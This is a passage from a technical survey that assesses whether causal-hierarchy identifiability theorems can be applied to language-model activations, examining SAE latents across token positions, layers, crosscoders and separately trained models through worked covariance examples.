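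A researcher could check the graph independently by removing one latent at timestep 899 and measuring whether the latents connected to it at timestep 500 change more than unconnected latents of similar activity. This intervention would test whether the graph describes the generator, but not whether it describes the natural images the generator was trained on.

### The language-model experiment

For text, Kong, Xie and colleagues used publicly available SAEs with Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model trained to follow instructions. They divided the tokens of each document in a sample of the Pile, a large text collection, into three consecutive segments. They took SAE latents from layer 18 in the first segment as low-level concepts, from layer 19 in the second as mid-level concepts, and from layer 20 in the third as high-level concepts. They then gave PC the indices of these latents.

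Later tokens can draw on earlier ones through attention, so they should carry more general information. This order agrees with the selection model, since low-level concepts come before high-level ones. The diffusion models compute them in the opposite order.

In one resulting graph, the top latent is 11859, which Kong, Xie and colleagues describe as a "yell mode" of capitalised words with a strong tone. Below it is latent 1033, for emphasis or intensity. The lowest level contains latents 304, 2009 and 2818, which they associate with importance, although the graph's caption describes latent 304 as representing entities mentioned throughout the text.

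The concepts in the example are plausibly related, but an unmeasured common cause could easily explain the relationship. Someone who writes an angry message usually stays angry throughout, so the writer's mood affects both the emphasis in the first two segments and the capital letters in the last, even if no segment's concepts cause those of another. PC has no variable for the mood, so it would tend to keep edges between the segments.

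The design also changes layer and position together. A latent counts as high-level because it comes from both layer 20 and the end of the document, so the graph cannot show whether either one matters, or which. Adjacent layers in the same model carry much the same information, so the difference between layers 18 and 20 is unlikely to produce three levels of abstraction.

An easy extension of the experiment would be to assign layer 20 to the first segment and layer 18 to the last, or to use a single layer for all three. If the graphs looked equally hierarchical, the levels would come more from how the researchers labelled the segments than from the concepts in them.

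## Token positions as observed variables

In the Gemma experiment with three text segments, each variable was separate partly because of its place in the document. A researcher could go further and treat each token position as an observed variable. One layer would then provide hundreds of vectors per text instead of one, which meets the first requirement on the checklist. Whether this approach meets the other requirements depends on how the positions enter the data.

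### Samples or variables

The data form a table with one row per sample and one column per observed variable. Most studies of SAE latents give each token a row and each latent a column, so positions 7 and 8 of a text are two samples of the same variables. A researcher can instead give each text a row and each position a column. Each entry is then the value of one chosen SAE latent at that position, or the whole vector if the theorem allows vectors.

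The second table requires aligned texts, because a covariance between columns 7 and 8 means little if column 7 holds a verb in one row and a comma in the next. Sentences built from a template are aligned if the words that fill each slot always take up the same number of tokens. But the words outside the slots are the same in every text, so their vectors do not vary before the first attention block. After that, they vary only with what attention brings in from earlier slots, so they have no noise of their own. Filling each slot at random, independently of the others, also removes any common cause that the test might have found.

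A compromise from time-series analysis is to make each row a short window of adjacent tokens and each column a position in the window, such as previous, current or next. Ordinary prose can supply the data if the process is stationary, meaning that the same rules govern it wherever in the text the window starts.

### Dependence and drift along a text

When tokens are the samples, the tests treat them as independent draws. Suppose two SAE latents are unrelated, but each has a correlation of $0.9^k$ with its own value $k$ tokens earlier. The variance of their sample correlation is then $(1 + 0.81)/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 9.5, times what it would be with independent draws. A million tokens therefore estimate the correlation about as precisely as 105,000 independent draws would, and a test at the 5 percent level that treats the tokens as independent will report a relationship about half the time.

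Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long a feature's signal lasts in Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. They trained ordinary SAEs and projected the residual stream at each token onto the decoder direction of SAE latent $j$. If $p_j^{(t)}$ is this projection at token $t$, $\bar p_j$ is its average over all tokens, and $f_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's activation, the persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

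$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{E[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0] - \bar p_j}{E[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0] - \bar p_j}$$

Persistence equals 1 if all of the increase in the projection remains and 0 if the projection is back to its average. It fell more slowly in natural documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents, so some of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. The decay rate varied widely across latents. In a second test, activations from earlier tokens helped to reconstruct later vectors, but only if they came from the same document.

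Two causal graphs could produce this persistence. The document's topic may be a common cause that acts on every position, or attention may copy information from earlier positions to later ones. $R_j(\tau)$ does not distinguish between them.

Dependence between samples reduces the information each one adds, while drift changes what they measure. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports drift in two language models. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, rose steadily with position. The correlation between tokens a fixed distance apart also varied with their position in the text. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance of the current one. This somewhat overstates the dependence, since 500 random directions would account for about 22 percent of the variance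 in a stream with 2,304 coordinates.

Drift can make a latent variable appear where none exists. Suppose four SAE latents are independent at every position, but the average of each is 0 in the first half of a text and 1 in the second. Pooling all the tokens gives every pair a covariance of 0.25, all three splits pass, and a search procedure places one latent variable above the four, which is the position in the text.

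Recording one token per text, at the same position each time, removes the drift and makes the draws nearly independent. There are easily enough texts to supply a million samples, but the model has to process each one separately. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined four unrelated texts end to end, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin. Most of the SAE latents switched on or off at the boundaries between texts, but some kept firing in later texts.

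SAEs designed for sequences do not remove the need for this precaution. The design in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reserves some latents for high-level concepts and trains them to take similar values on nearby tokens, so their smoothness is partly built in. Luo and colleagues let the training decide how slow each latent should be. Each one has a state $h$ that combines its previous value with the current activation $a$:

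$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Most latents ended training with a small $\lambda_j$, and a few with a large one. With $\lambda_j = 0.99$, half of an activation's contribution remains after 69 tokens. The slowest latents predicted a text's subject well, which makes them promising indicators of broad concepts if a researcher records them once per text. They would be poor choices if each token position is a variable, because each value of $h$ directly causes the next.

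Lubana and colleagues instead split each vector into a part that is predictable from the context and a new part, and assume only that the new part is uncorrelated over time. The new parts should therefore be closer to independent samples. But removing the predictable part also removes much of what stays constant in a text, such as its topic, and a hierarchy should contain these broad concepts.

### Attention as an effect between observed variables

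When positions are the variables, attention breaks the rule that observed variables must not act on one another. Let $y_1$ to $y_4$ be the values of one SAE latent at four aligned positions, and let $L$ be a property of the whole text that affects all of them. Attention also carries half of the value at position 2 to position 4:

$$y_i = L + e_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, 2, 3, \qquad y_4 = L + e_4 + 0.5\,y_2$$

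All of $L$ and $e_1$ to $e_4$ are independent with variance 1. The covariance of $y_4$ is 2 with $y_2$ and 1.5 with $y_1$ and $y_3$, and the other pairs have covariance 1. Two of the splits give

$$\Sigma_{\{1,2\},\{3,4\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.5 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\{2,4\},\{1,3\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

with determinants 0.5 and 0.

The first result shows that no single variable separates positions 1 and 2 from positions 3 and 4. The link from 2 to 4 crosses this split, so blocking every path requires both $L$ and $y_2$. The second result shows that one variable is enough when positions 2 and 4 are on the same side, because the link then adds nothing to the covariances between the sides. The third split fails, with a determinant of −0.5. One pass and two failures could equally mean that positions 2 and 4 share one latent variable and positions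 1 and 3 share another, as in the earlier example of a direct effect.

A researcher studying a transformer has an advantage over a psychologist with a questionnaire, however. Information in the network flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so a link between positions 2 and 4 can only run from 2 to 4. The researcher can also block attention from position 4 to position 2 and repeat the test. In the example, the first determinant would fall from 0.5 to 0, which would not happen if a second latent variable were responsible. In a real network, the researcher would also have to block indirect routes, such as from 2 to 3 in one layer and from 3 to 4 in the next.

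Real attention links far more than one pair of positions. If position 2 also takes half the value at position 1, so that $y_2 = L + e_2 + 0.5\,y_1$, the three determinants have sizes 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and no split passes. Standard attention gives every earlier position some weight, however small, so with enough samples every split should fail. The 2023 theorem of Dong and colleagues would still need enough pure children. In this example, positions 1 and 3 have $L$ as their only parent, but if every position drew on all the earlier ones, only position 1 would.

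Before the first attention block, the network has not moved any information between positions. The tokens are still statistically dependent, because a writer who has just written "New" is more likely to write "York" whatever the topic.

### A theorem for sequences of activation vectors

If effects across positions are unavoidable, one can put them into the model. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, take the whole residual stream vector $x_t$ at each token as the observed variable. The latent variables $z_t$ are concepts, which combine linearly to give the vector and also affect one another:

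$$x_t = A z_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrix $B_\tau$ contains the effects of concepts $\tau$ tokens earlier, and $M$ contains the effects of concepts on one another within the same token, which must not form a cycle. Attention therefore appears as an effect between latent variables, which the theorem allows. The observed variables need not be pure children, because $A$ is invertible and the vector determines every concept exactly. However, the vector must have no noise of its own, and the only levels are the order that $M$ gives the concepts.

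Song and colleagues first relied on an existing theorem for nonlinear processes. Its density condition requires the latent variables to have a smooth distribution with positive density at every combination of values, which concepts absent from most tokens do not satisfy. Its variability condition requires changes in earlier concepts to alter the shape of the later concepts' distribution in enough independent ways, and the number required grows with the number of links. Its sparsity condition applies to the network of direct dependences across three consecutive tokens, where no concept may have a neighbour that is linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. For example, "month" would fail if it were linked to "full date" and everything else linked to "month" were also linked to "full date". Recovering the causal graph as well requires any two linked concepts in the same token to have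 different causes in earlier tokens.

The variability condition turned out to be impossible to meet in a linear model with links inside a token. In the version for the NeurIPS conference, Song and colleagues prove this and replace the theorem. Two concepts are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first affects the second within a token with strength 0.5, and let $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ be the second derivatives of the log-densities of the two noise terms. The second derivatives of the log-density of $z_t$, given the past, are

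$$h_{11} = \psi_1 + 0.25\,\psi_2, \qquad h_{22} = \psi_2, \qquad h_{12} = -0.5\,\psi_2$$

The condition requires all three to vary independently as the past changes. But $h_{12}$ is always $-0.5$ times $h_{22}$, whatever the past.

The new theorem uses covariances between activation vectors at different lags. It requires noise that is independent across tokens and concepts, with at most one Gaussian component, and a process that does not grow without limit. The matrix for the longest lag must have full rank, and the latent variables cannot outnumber the coordinates of the activation vector. These conditions determine the noise terms up to order and sign, but not $A$, $B_\tau$ and $M$ separately, because many combinations of the three fit equally well.

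Song and colleagues add a sparsity condition on $M$ meant to single out the individual concepts. Every concept that affects others in the same token must affect at least one that no other concept in that token affects. If we ignore causes in earlier tokens, this is the same as requiring each such concept to have a pure child among the latent variables.

However, the condition is not sufficient. In the example with two concepts, replace $z_{t,2}$ with $z_{t,2} - 0.5\,z_{t,1}$ and adjust $A$ and $B_\tau$ to match. The new model produces the same activations but has no links inside a token, so preferring a sparse $M$ selects the wrong model. The proof misses this case because it leaves out cancellation against the diagonal of $I - M$. In practice, Song and colleagues also penalise links across tokens, which could favour the true model if the substitution makes those links much denser, but the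 stated result does not include this penalty.

### Linearity and width

Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are nonlinear but give several reasons for using a linear model. Many successful interpretability methods treat the network as locally linear, a linear model is easier to understand, and linear approximations often capture much of the variance in activations, especially between features in one layer. Nonlinear methods also do not scale. One ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another could not go beyond 16.

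These arguments are stronger for the map from concepts to the vector than for the links between tokens. Attention weights depend on content, so attention can link a noun to an adjective one token back in one sentence and six tokens back in another. In the model, however, the coefficient for a given lag is the same in every text. Song and colleagues partly allow for this by including lags of up to 20 tokens and reporting the largest coefficient across lags for each pair of concepts.

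The model's width conflicts with the theory more directly. They used Pythia-160m, so the theorem allows at most 768 latent variables, one for each coordinate. Training with 768 latents was less stable, and their main examples use 3,072. In a footnote to the earlier version, they argue that the map still counts as invertible if few concepts are active at once. As with the three directions in a plane, sparsity may make the values recoverable, but it does not give them the positive density that the original theorem assumed. The new theorem has a similar problem, since 3,072 linear functions of 768 numbers cannot have 3,072 independent noise terms. The trained model keeps only the strongest SAE latents at each token, which removes the exact linear relations but also makes the encoder nonlinear, so the linear theorem does not cover it.

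### What the method recovered

In Song and colleagues' simulations with known concepts, the average correlation between each true latent variable and its estimate stayed at about 0.9 for sizes up to 1,024. These simulations had as many observed coordinates as latent variables, so they did not test superposition.

For real activations, they chose three kinds of text with an obvious sequence. American appeal judgments, for example, often have "APPEALS" near the start and "AFFIRMED" near the end. The score is the coefficient for the expected link divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients, so a high score means the link stands out. Their method scored 19.95 on legal text, 8.63 on XML and 2.66 on email. The baseline used an ordinary SAE and then regressed each token's latents on those of earlier tokens. It scored 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74, in the same order.

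Some of this gap may come from the sparsity penalty in their method, which the baseline regression lacks. If the expected coefficient is 0.5 and the others have a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 1. Shrinking the others to a tenth of their size raises the score to 10, even though the expected coefficient is still 0.5. A regression with the same penalty would be a fairer comparison.

Song and colleagues also used SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well single latents predict known concepts, and the interpretability score measures how well automatic explanations predict when a latent fires.

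| Measure | Song and colleagues | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | 0.0108 | 0.0110 | 0.0097 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.6736 | 0.6555 | 0.7141 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.0139 | 0.0141 | 0.0280 |
| Interpretability (higher is better) | 0.6883 | 0.6791 | 0.6822 |

Their model performs about as well as an ordinary SAE on SAEBench. They expected no more than this, because the benchmark does not test relations between concepts. An appendix gives the same four scores for a simplified model of Gemma 2 2B that has no links across tokens, so the comparison may not involve the temporal part of the method.

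The individual links are plausible. Adjectives of nationality lead to the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and keywords of official language lead to verbs such as "deny" and "order", with a coefficient of 0.99. The links within a token are much weaker, at 0.23, 0.16 and 0.02 in the main examples. However, the SAE latents that these links connect do not seem to be single concepts. The paper describes latent 2592 as the location of a court in one example, and as "research", "magazine" and "module" in others. It also notes that strongly linked latents tend to fire on very similar prompts. This would be expected if the type of document were a common cause of both latents.

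### Several levels from adjacent tokens

The model of Song and colleagues has one layer of latent variables. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for $L$ layers. At each time step, every layer depends on its own previous state, and every layer except the top one also depends on the layer above it. Only the lowest layer affects the observed vector $x_t$, which may have noise of its own. The theorem recovers all $L$ layers together, up to an invertible transformation, from $2L+1$ adjacent observations, so three layers require seven tokens.

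The proof treats the past, the present and the future as three separate measurements of the current latent state $z_t$. Given $z_t$, they must be independent. If all the variables took finitely many values, one could write the probabilities of each future given each past as a matrix $Q$, and the probabilities of each future together with a particular current observation $x$ as $Q_x$. Then

$$Q = FG, \qquad Q_x = F D_x G, \qquad Q_x Q^{-1} = F D_x F^{-1}$$

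where $F$ contains the probabilities of each future given each latent state, $G$ contains those of each latent state given the past, and the diagonal matrix $D_x$ contains the probability of $x$ in each latent state. The last equation is an eigenvalue decomposition, so data on the observed variables alone determine $F$ and $D_x$. The full proof extends this to continuous variables.

The number $2L+1$ comes from counting dimensions. If every layer has as many variables as $x_t$ has coordinates, distinguishing all the states of $L$ layers takes at least $L$ future vectors and $L$ past ones, and the current vector adds one more. The theorem formalizes this by requiring the relevant maps between distributions to be injective, so that different distributions of the latent state lead to different distributions of the future, and likewise between the future and the past. It also requires densities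 to be bounded and continuous, and any two latent states to give different distributions of the current observation.

Separating the layers, and then the variables within each layer, requires further variability conditions like the one that failed for Song and colleagues. By the same argument, these conditions cannot hold if the relations among the latent variables are linear. In simulations with nonlinear relations, the average correlation between true and estimated latent variables ranged from 0.77 on the hardest dataset to 0.94. The best rival method reached 0.61 on the hardest dataset. Li, Fu and colleagues also applied the method to climate records and human motion, but not to language models.

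Activations fit the theorem poorly, mainly because of the independence condition. Attention at a later token can retrieve a name from hundreds of tokens back, even if the current vector contains no trace of it. The past and future would therefore be independent given the latent state $z_t$ only if $z_t$ included everything that later tokens might retrieve. That amount grows as the text gets longer, but the theorem fixes the size of $z_t$ in advance. The growth in dimension that Lubana and colleagues found suggests that no fixed size would be right for a whole document.

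Each layer can also have at most as many variables as the vector has coordinates. Superposition means there are more features than coordinates, so a layer containing all the features would be too large, although a layer of broader concepts might fit. The hierarchy must also be strict, with broad concepts affecting the vector only through narrower ones. In a residual stream, a broad concept such as "this text is in French" may well have its own direction, and would then affect the vector directly. A recurrent network, which passes information forward only through a state of fixed size, would at least meet the independence condition.

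## Layers as observed variables

A transformer's layers also provide several vectors for the same text. GPT-2 small produces 12 vectors for each token, and they need no alignment across texts because layer 7 is always the same layer. A researcher could measure the strength of one concept at each layer and treat the measurements as indicators of a common cause. However, layers depend on one another more directly than token positions do, because each layer's vector is the previous layer's vector with something added, while positions affect one another only through attention.

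### A chain of readouts

Let $d$ be the concept's direction and $r_\ell = d \cdot x_\ell$ its readout at layer $\ell$. The update rule for the residual stream gives

$$r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell + d \cdot (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

so each readout is the previous one plus whatever the two blocks wrote along $d$. In the simplest case, a latent variable $L$ affects the first readout and every later update is independent noise:

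$$r_1 = L + e_1, \quad r_2 = r_1 + e_2, \quad r_3 = r_2 + e_3, \quad r_4 = r_3 + e_4$$

In the base example, all four indicators measure $L$ directly, but here only $r_1$ does. If $L$ and the noises each have variance 1, the readouts have variances 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the covariance of any two is the variance of the earlier one. Hence

$$\Sigma_{\{1,2\},\{3,4\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\{1,3\},\{2,4\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

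with determinants 0 and 2. The remaining split also gives 2.

The determinant would be 0 even without $L$, because the rows would then be $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, so the zero is not evidence for $L$. Given $r_2$, the first readout carries no further information about $r_3$ and $r_4$, so $r_2$ alone separates the pairs. No test on these readouts could detect $L$, because it enters them only as part of the sum $L + e_1$. A researcher who tested only early layers against late ones, the most natural split, would conclude that one latent variable explains all four readouts. The researcher therefore needs to test all three splits.

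One pass and two failures can also suggest two latent variables, one behind layers 1 and 2 and the other behind layers 3 and 4, which would look like an early-stage concept and a late-stage one. In this example the fitted model is visibly flawed because it leaves $r_2$ and $r_3$ with no noise of their own, so the supposed latent variables are just those two readouts, up to scale. Independent errors in the readouts would hide this flaw. Longer chains produce more spurious variables. For example, testing the odd layers against the even ones in a chain of 12 readouts gives rank 6.

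In a real network the updates are not independent noise, because each block reads the whole vector and attention brings in information from other positions. This can add dependence between the readouts, but it does not remove the chain. The diffusion timesteps that Kong, Xie and colleagues used as levels have the same problem, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

### Two layers as two views

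A researcher can also use the two-view model behind the 2023 theorem of Kong, Huang and colleagues on its own, without pure children or splits. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of model to any number of measurements, or views. Each view $x_k$ depends on a shared block of latent variables, $c$, and on private latent variables. The map from these variables to the view must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so the view determines them exactly. The latent variables may cause one another, but they must have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.

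The method trains an encoder $g_k$ for each view, with as many outputs as $c$ has variables. With two views, the encoders minimise

$$E\,\|g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2)\| - H(g_1(x_1)) - H(g_2(x_2))$$

The first term rewards agreement between the encoders, which they can reach only by ignoring private content. The entropy terms $H$ reward outputs that spread evenly over their range, which prevents the encoders from all producing the same constant. Yao, Xu and colleagues prove that at the minimum each encoder's output is a smooth, invertible function of $c$. They also extend the result to cases where the size of $c$ is unknown.

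The theorem recovers $c$ as a block without separating the variables inside it. Additional views can narrow the block. If views 1 and 2 share "French" and "formal", while views 1 and 3 share "French" and "past tense", only "French" is common to both pairs.

Two layers do not fit this model well. In the chain, the first view is $r_1$ and the second is $r_1 + e_2$. The second view is a single number made from two latent variables, so the map from those variables to the view has no inverse, and the encoders' outputs cannot match exactly unless they are constant. If $e_2$ were zero, the views would be identical and applying the theorem would give $r_1$, which the researcher already had.

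Whole vectors allow more possibilities, because a transformer block can write new content into directions that the earlier vector left empty. But if all the earlier content can be recovered from the later layer, the shared block is everything in the earlier vector. The theorem identifies this shared block only up to an invertible map, so the earlier vector is already a valid answer. The result is informative only if the earlier layer has private content, which the network discards before the later layer.

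The theorems also require an inverse, so a layer can carry no more latent variables than it has coordinates. If the earlier layer is already at this limit, the later layer can gain a latent variable only by losing another. Under superposition, a layer represents more features than it has coordinates, so no inverse exists if every feature counts as a latent variable.

### How long features persist

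How much private content a layer has depends on what disappears between layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) report that the vectors at adjacent layers are fairly similar, and more so in larger models. They trained a single SAE on the vectors from all layers, so each SAE latent has the same direction at every layer. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

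Lawson and colleagues found that, for a given token, a latent was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. They measured this by computing the variance of the layer at which a latent is active. Over 10 million tokens, the variance for one latent was 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all latents together. For one latent on one token, it was only about 1 to 10 percent of that latent's overall variance. They then used a tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's vector into the last layer's terms. This lowered the variance for one latent over all tokens to 37 to 41 percent of the variance for all latents and spread activity on single tokens over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained.

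If a latent fires at only one layer per token, at most one of its values at four layers can be nonzero for each token. As with mutually exclusive concepts, these values would have negative covariances that pass the rank test on all three splits even without a common cause. The SAE may partly cause this pattern because it keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each vector, so a latent can drop out while its direction is still present.

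Other studies train a separate SAE at each layer and look for matching latents. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares activations over 10 million tokens. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares decoder directions. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) pairs latents one to one by their weights, then uses a language model to judge whether the two latents' descriptions mean the same thing.

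| Study | Model | Criterion for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Correlation of at least 0.95 | More than half of features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Cosine similarity of at least 0.3 | 86.8% of layer 0 features have no match in layer 1, then 16.0% from layer 1 to 2; 60–70% persist at later steps |
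| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Cosine similarity of at least 0.3 | 82.8% have no match from layer 0 to 1, then 51.9%, and later under 5% |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Descriptions judged the same | Almost no matches before layer 10; from there, similarity declines but lasts about five layers |

The results differ largely because the criteria differ. A correlation of 0.95 is a strict threshold. In the chain above, neighbouring readouts have correlations of 0.82, 0.87 and 0.89, so this criterion would count every one of them as disappearing, although each readout contains all of the previous one. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is lenient, since two directions with that similarity are more than 70 degrees apart. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the lack of early matches mainly to their SAEs, whose average number of active latents varies sharply in the first layers, from 141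 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3.

Cho and colleagues found a large break after layer 0 in both models. The vector at layer 0 still mostly encodes the token itself, so an early layer and a much later one are the best candidates for two views with private content. But a feature can vanish from the SAE latents while its information survives in another form. Balcells and colleagues found no sign of vanished features in the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and suggest that these features may have split or merged. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) reports that in a 36-layer model, features from the earliest layers weaken in the middle and partly return near the output. For the two-view theorem, content is private only if no smooth function can recover it from the other layer, a stricter condition than any these studies tested.

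With several layers, the overlaps between blocks could at least sort content by how long it lasts, but this would not produce a hierarchy of generality. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that features for single words, which are about as specific as features get, persisted more strongly than other features.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads from several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from one set of latents. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give an example of why this helps. Two features persist through five layers, and the network combines them into a third feature, present in the last three layers. An ideal crosscoder would find three features, whereas separate SAEs at each layer would find 13, and most of the connections between those 13 would link a feature to its own copy in a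 later layer.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most latents were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. Their directions were more stable than chance but still changed considerably, even across layers where the latent remained strong. For many concepts, a fixed direction $d$ that fits at one layer will therefore fit poorly at others.

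These results come from the decoder's weights, which can overstate how many layers a latent depends on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, removed one layer at a time from a crosscoder's input and measured how much each latent's activation changed. They divided the sum of these changes by the largest one, giving a score that ranges from 1, when a latent depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all eight. Standard crosscoder latents scored about 2 on average, while the same calculation on decoder weights gave more than 7.

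Their own design ties each latent's weights across layers and hides random layers during training, which roughly doubled the score. Latents that depended on many layers tended to represent meanings, such as US states and cities, while those that depended on a single layer detected digits or punctuation.

A crosscoder removes the chain by merging a feature's copies across layers into one variable. This leaves one indicator instead of several, so the other indicators the theorems require would again have to come from other features. Hiding layers during training does not change this, because it favors latents that can be read from any of several redundant copies, and redundant copies have no separate noise.

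Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, tried to use crosscoders to trace a hierarchy of concepts through the layers of GPT-2. They added a penalty that pushes latents linked in a graph of similar sentences towards similar values. The penalised crosscoder reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one (scoring 0.935 against 0.940) and recovered the graph's neighbourhoods about equally well. They left tests of parent and child concepts for later work. The penalty would complicate a rank test, because it creates some of the covariances that the test would attribute to latent variables.

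### Block outputs in place of the accumulated state

Subtracting each state from the next removes the accumulation and leaves what each block added. In the chain example, the four additions are $L + e_1$, $e_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$. They are uncorrelated, so a rank test correctly finds no common cause. If every block instead wrote its own estimate of $L$, with separate noise, the outputs would match the base example and all three splits would pass.

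But blocks read from the stream that earlier blocks wrote to. Let $u_1 = L + e_1$, and let each later block add half of the value it reads, plus noise:

$$u_k = 0.5\,(u_1 + \dots + u_{k-1}) + e_k$$

The split $\{u_1,u_2\}$ against $\{u_3,u_4\}$ has determinant 0, and the other two splits have determinants with absolute value 0.25. This is the same pattern as in the accumulated states, and again only the first variable measures $L$ directly.

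Lindsey and colleagues describe two successive layers as almost parallel branches, except that the earlier one influences the later. Block outputs are good indicators to the extent that this influence is weak and the blocks draw on different evidence. Attention blocks in different layers could draw on different evidence by retrieving signs of the same topic from different earlier words. Two MLP blocks that read the same content in the stream would both repeat any error in it.

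Evidence from trained models suggests that the path matters. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compared features in the stream of Gemma 2 2B with their closest matches in the previous state and in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Features that seemed to come from the MLP became less common after layer 18, where most features came from the previous state. Removing the closest match switched off the later feature much more often than removing one of the five closest at random, so many of these links are causal.

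Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder that reads the stream before an MLP block and reconstructs both the stream and the block's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, only in the output, and in both. New features in the output were often more abstract than the features that produced them. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness, and the features that contributed most to it responded to particular words such as "special". The general feature is therefore an effect of the specific ones, whereas in most of the theorems the general variable is the cause.

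Researchers can cut the paths between blocks by subtracting one block's output from what later blocks read, then repeat the rank tests, as with attention between positions. In the example, cutting every path between the blocks would leave the four outputs uncorrelated, which would show that $L$ is not their common cause.

### Separately trained models as views

Two models that read the same text do not exchange activations, so using one vector from each avoids the chain. Each model may also represent things that the other does not, which would provide the private content that the two-view theorem allows.

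A model and its fine-tuned version are too similar to provide much distinct information. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Only four to five thousand latents were exclusive to each model, so about 99 percent were shared. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that how closely the shared latents matched depended on the crosscoder. The two models' directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, for 90 percent of shared latents with a standard sparsity penalty but 61 percent with BatchTopK. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to be polysemantic and active on many tokens, which makes them poor evidence of concepts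 private to one model.

Separately trained models come closer to meeting the theorem's requirements. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary five-layer transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder reserved some latents for shared features and explained about 87 percent of the variance. That figure includes both shared and exclusive latents, so it does not show how large the shared block is. The mixture-of-experts model had significantly fewer features of its own than the ordinary transformer.

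The overlap may be modest even for simple features. Cho and colleagues found a counterpart in Gemma for 24 percent of GPT-2's single-word features, although they compared written explanations instead of activations. The overlap also varies by layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on three models of different sizes and found that the early layers of all three had much in common, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model differed from those of the other two.

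Even an ideal pair of models would share more than concepts, because both read the same words. Suppose that two words in a text each reflect a topic $L$, so that $w_1 = L + e_1$ and $w_2 = L + e_2$, with all variances 1. Model A records both words as $a_1$ and $a_2$, and model B records them as $b_1$ and $b_2$. Then

$$\Sigma_{\{a_1,a_2\},\{b_1,b_2\}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

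with determinant 3. The rank is 2 because separating the models takes both words, and independent errors in the models' records would not change it. The two-view theorem would likewise return the words as the shared block, along with everything else that both models record about the text.

The noise would be separate if each model read a different half of the document. But then a second model is unnecessary, since one model could read the two halves separately.

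## The whole activation vector as a single observation

The two-view theorem needs a second measurement with its own information, which is hard to get from another layer or another model. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from one high-dimensional observation, such as an image. In a language model, that observation could be the residual stream vector for one token at one layer.

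Their model is

$$x = g(d, c)$$

where $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$ are discrete latent variables, each with finitely many values, and $c$ are continuous ones, such as size or lighting. Higher-level discrete variables affect $x$ only through $d$. A dog's breed, for example, influences the shapes of its eyes and nose. The method first recovers $d_1$ to $d_n$ from $x$, then treats them as the observed variables of a hierarchy above them.

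### Recovering the joint state

The first stage begins by finding the joint state of $d$, which is the combination of values it takes. It requires $c$ to range over a closed, connected set and $g$ to be invertible. For each fixed $d$, both $g$ and its inverse must also be continuous in $c$.

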